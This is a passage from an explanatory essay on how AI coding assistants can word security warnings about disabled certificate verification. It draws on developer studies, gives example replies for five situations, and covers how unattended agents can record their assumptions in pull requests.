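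Most of the SpotBugs advantage came from one sample, where the program could log sensitive data. SonarQube's sample solution for that flaw didn't match any of the fixes on offer, and the researchers suspect that this confused people. Participants rated example code as the most useful part of a warning, yet it made almost no difference to their answers. An assistant has an advantage because it can write the fix for the developer's own line instead of showing a stock example.

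The logging sample also shows why the consequence needs its own sentence. When the researchers asked participants to explain the problem to a colleague, 28 of those who had read a full warning didn't mention security. Some thought the advice to use a logger was about debugging.

Mamede and colleagues tested reports closer to what today's assistants produce, with explanations and fixes that GPT-4o wrote from CodeQL's findings. Twenty-five developers repaired memory flaws in C programs of about 100 lines. The researchers estimated that developers who wrote a correct fix took 67% as long with these reports as with CodeQL's own, saving about 105 seconds. CodeQL's reports didn't suggest a fix, so the time saved may be due more to the suggested fixes than to the layout.

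The developers also marked which parts had helped them understand the flaw:

| Part of the report | Novices (14) | Intermediate (7) | Experts (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location in the code | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Suggested patch | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Explanation in plain language | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| How data moves through the program | 79% | 100% | 50% |
| Severity | 57% | 86% | 100% |
| CWE number | 21% | 29% | 50% |

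The 50% figure for experts represents only two of four people. Still, the novices found a severity label much less helpful than an explanation, and they probably depend most on the warning. "Someone on the café's Wi-Fi could take your key" is likely to help them more than "High (CWE-295)".

In *Listen to Developers* (2020), developers helped design warnings for encryption libraries. Neither that study nor the experiments already described tested how people respond to a warning which states that the tool doesn't know where the code runs. No published study seems to have compared conditional and unconditional warnings from a chat assistant. The advice to name the condition therefore rests on the reasoning above, and an experiment could overturn it, for instance by showing that developers take "if" to mean they can ignore the warning.

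### Replies for five situations

**The unit test.** The assistant has read the whole test and seen that the server is local and that the order and key are invented. It can leave the setting unmentioned, unless the developer asked for a security review:

> `verify=False` is harmless in this test because the request sends an invented order and key to a server on the same machine. If someone might copy the line elsewhere, you could pass `verify="certs/test-server.pem"` instead.

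A worse reply overstates the danger:

> CRITICAL: this code exposes your customers' payment details to attackers. Fix it before you continue.

The test has no customers, and the developer may take the next "CRITICAL" less seriously.

**The prototype in the café.** Here the assistant knows that `auth` holds the developer's own working key:

> This request sends your API key without checking who receives it. On shared Wi-Fi, someone could take the key and run up charges on your account. Removing `verify=False` restores the check. If you have already run this on a network you don't trust, the key should be replaced too.

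It would be worse to ask a question that misses the danger:

> Is this code running in production?

She would truthfully answer no, and the assistant might then drop the subject while her key stayed exposed.

**The tutorial answer.** The person writing it wants to help others get rid of a certificate error:

> Readers who copy this line will turn off certificate verification in their own programs, and you can't know what those programs send. I'd show `verify="path/to/server-cert.pem"` instead, which removes the error for a server with a self-signed certificate and keeps verification on.

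A vague disclaimer is much weaker:

> Note: this may have security implications. Use with caution.

A reader in a hurry can't act on "caution", and the insecure line is still the one on the page to copy.

**The payment client.** The assistant has confirmed that the service is live and that no proxy or other check replaces the one that is off:

> The live payment client doesn't verify the payment provider's certificate (`payments/client.py`, line 48). An attacker on the network path can read customers' payment details, take the shop's key and forge payment confirmations. I recommend turning verification back on today, but testing the connection first, because orders will stop if the provider's certificate fails the check.

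In this case the needless question is about intent:

> Did you disable certificate verification on purpose?

Customers are exposed whatever she answers, and waiting for her reply delays the repair. If she did have a reason, the connection test will probably reveal it.

**Nothing known.** A user pastes the line into a chat and asks why the request is slow. The assistant should answer that question, then add:

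> Separately, `verify=False` makes this request accept any server that answers. I can't see where `url` comes from, but if it can point outside your own machine, someone on the network path could read your key and the order, or forge the reply. Deleting the setting fixes this. If the server has a self-signed certificate, you can set `verify` to the path of that certificate instead.

There are two tempting ways to get this wrong:

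> Your payment system is wide open to attack.

> Depending on your use case, this could be a security concern, so please review it carefully.

In the first warning, the assistant invents a payment system. The second warning avoids being wrong only by leaving out the use case, the concern and what to review.

### When an agent edits code unattended

An agent working unattended should record its assumptions beside its warnings in the pull request description, so that a reviewer reads them before merging. If they are only in a chat log, the reviewer may never see them.

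Developers' preferences give some support for this timing. Danilova, Naiakshina and Smith (2020), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, interviewed 26 developers and students, held a focus group with seven researchers and then surveyed 50 professionals. In the survey, 64% wanted security warnings before they committed code, the most popular choice, though many also wanted them earlier. Among types of warning, markers beside the code scored highest on average and pop-ups lowest, but 11 of the 50 preferred pop-ups to markers.

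Some of the interviewees wanted reviewers to see any unsolved warnings when a colleague merged code. Others worried that a warning passed to a colleague would never get fixed. One imagined a developer thinking, "Reporting frees me of responsibility!" An agent's note therefore needs a specific request to someone who can answer it:

```
Assumption (not confirmed): tests/helpers/client.py runs only in tests.
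Evidence: its path; no import of it in this repository outside tests/.
Not checked: other repositories that use this package.
If wrong: a live service would accept any server's certificate.
Reviewer: please confirm before merging.
```

The words "not confirmed" are important. If the agent writes `# test only` beside the setting, its guess becomes naming evidence for whoever reads the file next. That reader may be another language model, and Liu and Gao's experiments suggest models are likely to accept the comment without checking it.

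The note should also remain after the merge if nobody has resolved the question. In *Acknowledged Hotspots have no security relevance*, a post on SonarSource's forum, a user argued that auditors need to find acknowledged weaknesses in the analyser's reports because a team may live with one for a program's whole life. The agent can open an issue in the tracker and link to it from the code.

Often the agent can avoid the assumption altogether by making the code safe wherever it runs. In this version, a developer can turn verification off only for a server on her own machine:

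```python
def must_verify(url):
    local = urlsplit(url).hostname in {"localhost", "127.0.0.1"}
    switched_off = os.getenv("DEV_SKIP_TLS_VERIFY") == "1"
    return not (local and switched_off)

requests.post(url, json=order, headers=auth,
              verify=must_verify(url), allow_redirects=False)
```

Verification is on by default. If someone sets the variable on the live system by mistake, requests to the payment provider still verify the certificate, because the provider's address isn't local. The last argument stops Requests from following a redirect from the local server to an outside one with verification still off.

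A simpler switch would check only whether a variable such as `APP_ENV` equals `development`. When Danilova and colleagues interviewed developers, several wanted to silence warnings in test projects, but some feared that a project would be released while still in test mode, which could happen with this switch. `must_verify` doesn't depend on anyone remembering to change the mode, because it checks whether the traffic stays on one machine, which is what makes the exception safe.

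The function doesn't help with a shared test server on another machine, where a configurable certificate path works better. An agent that can't test the live connection should say so in the pull request description, whichever change it makes.
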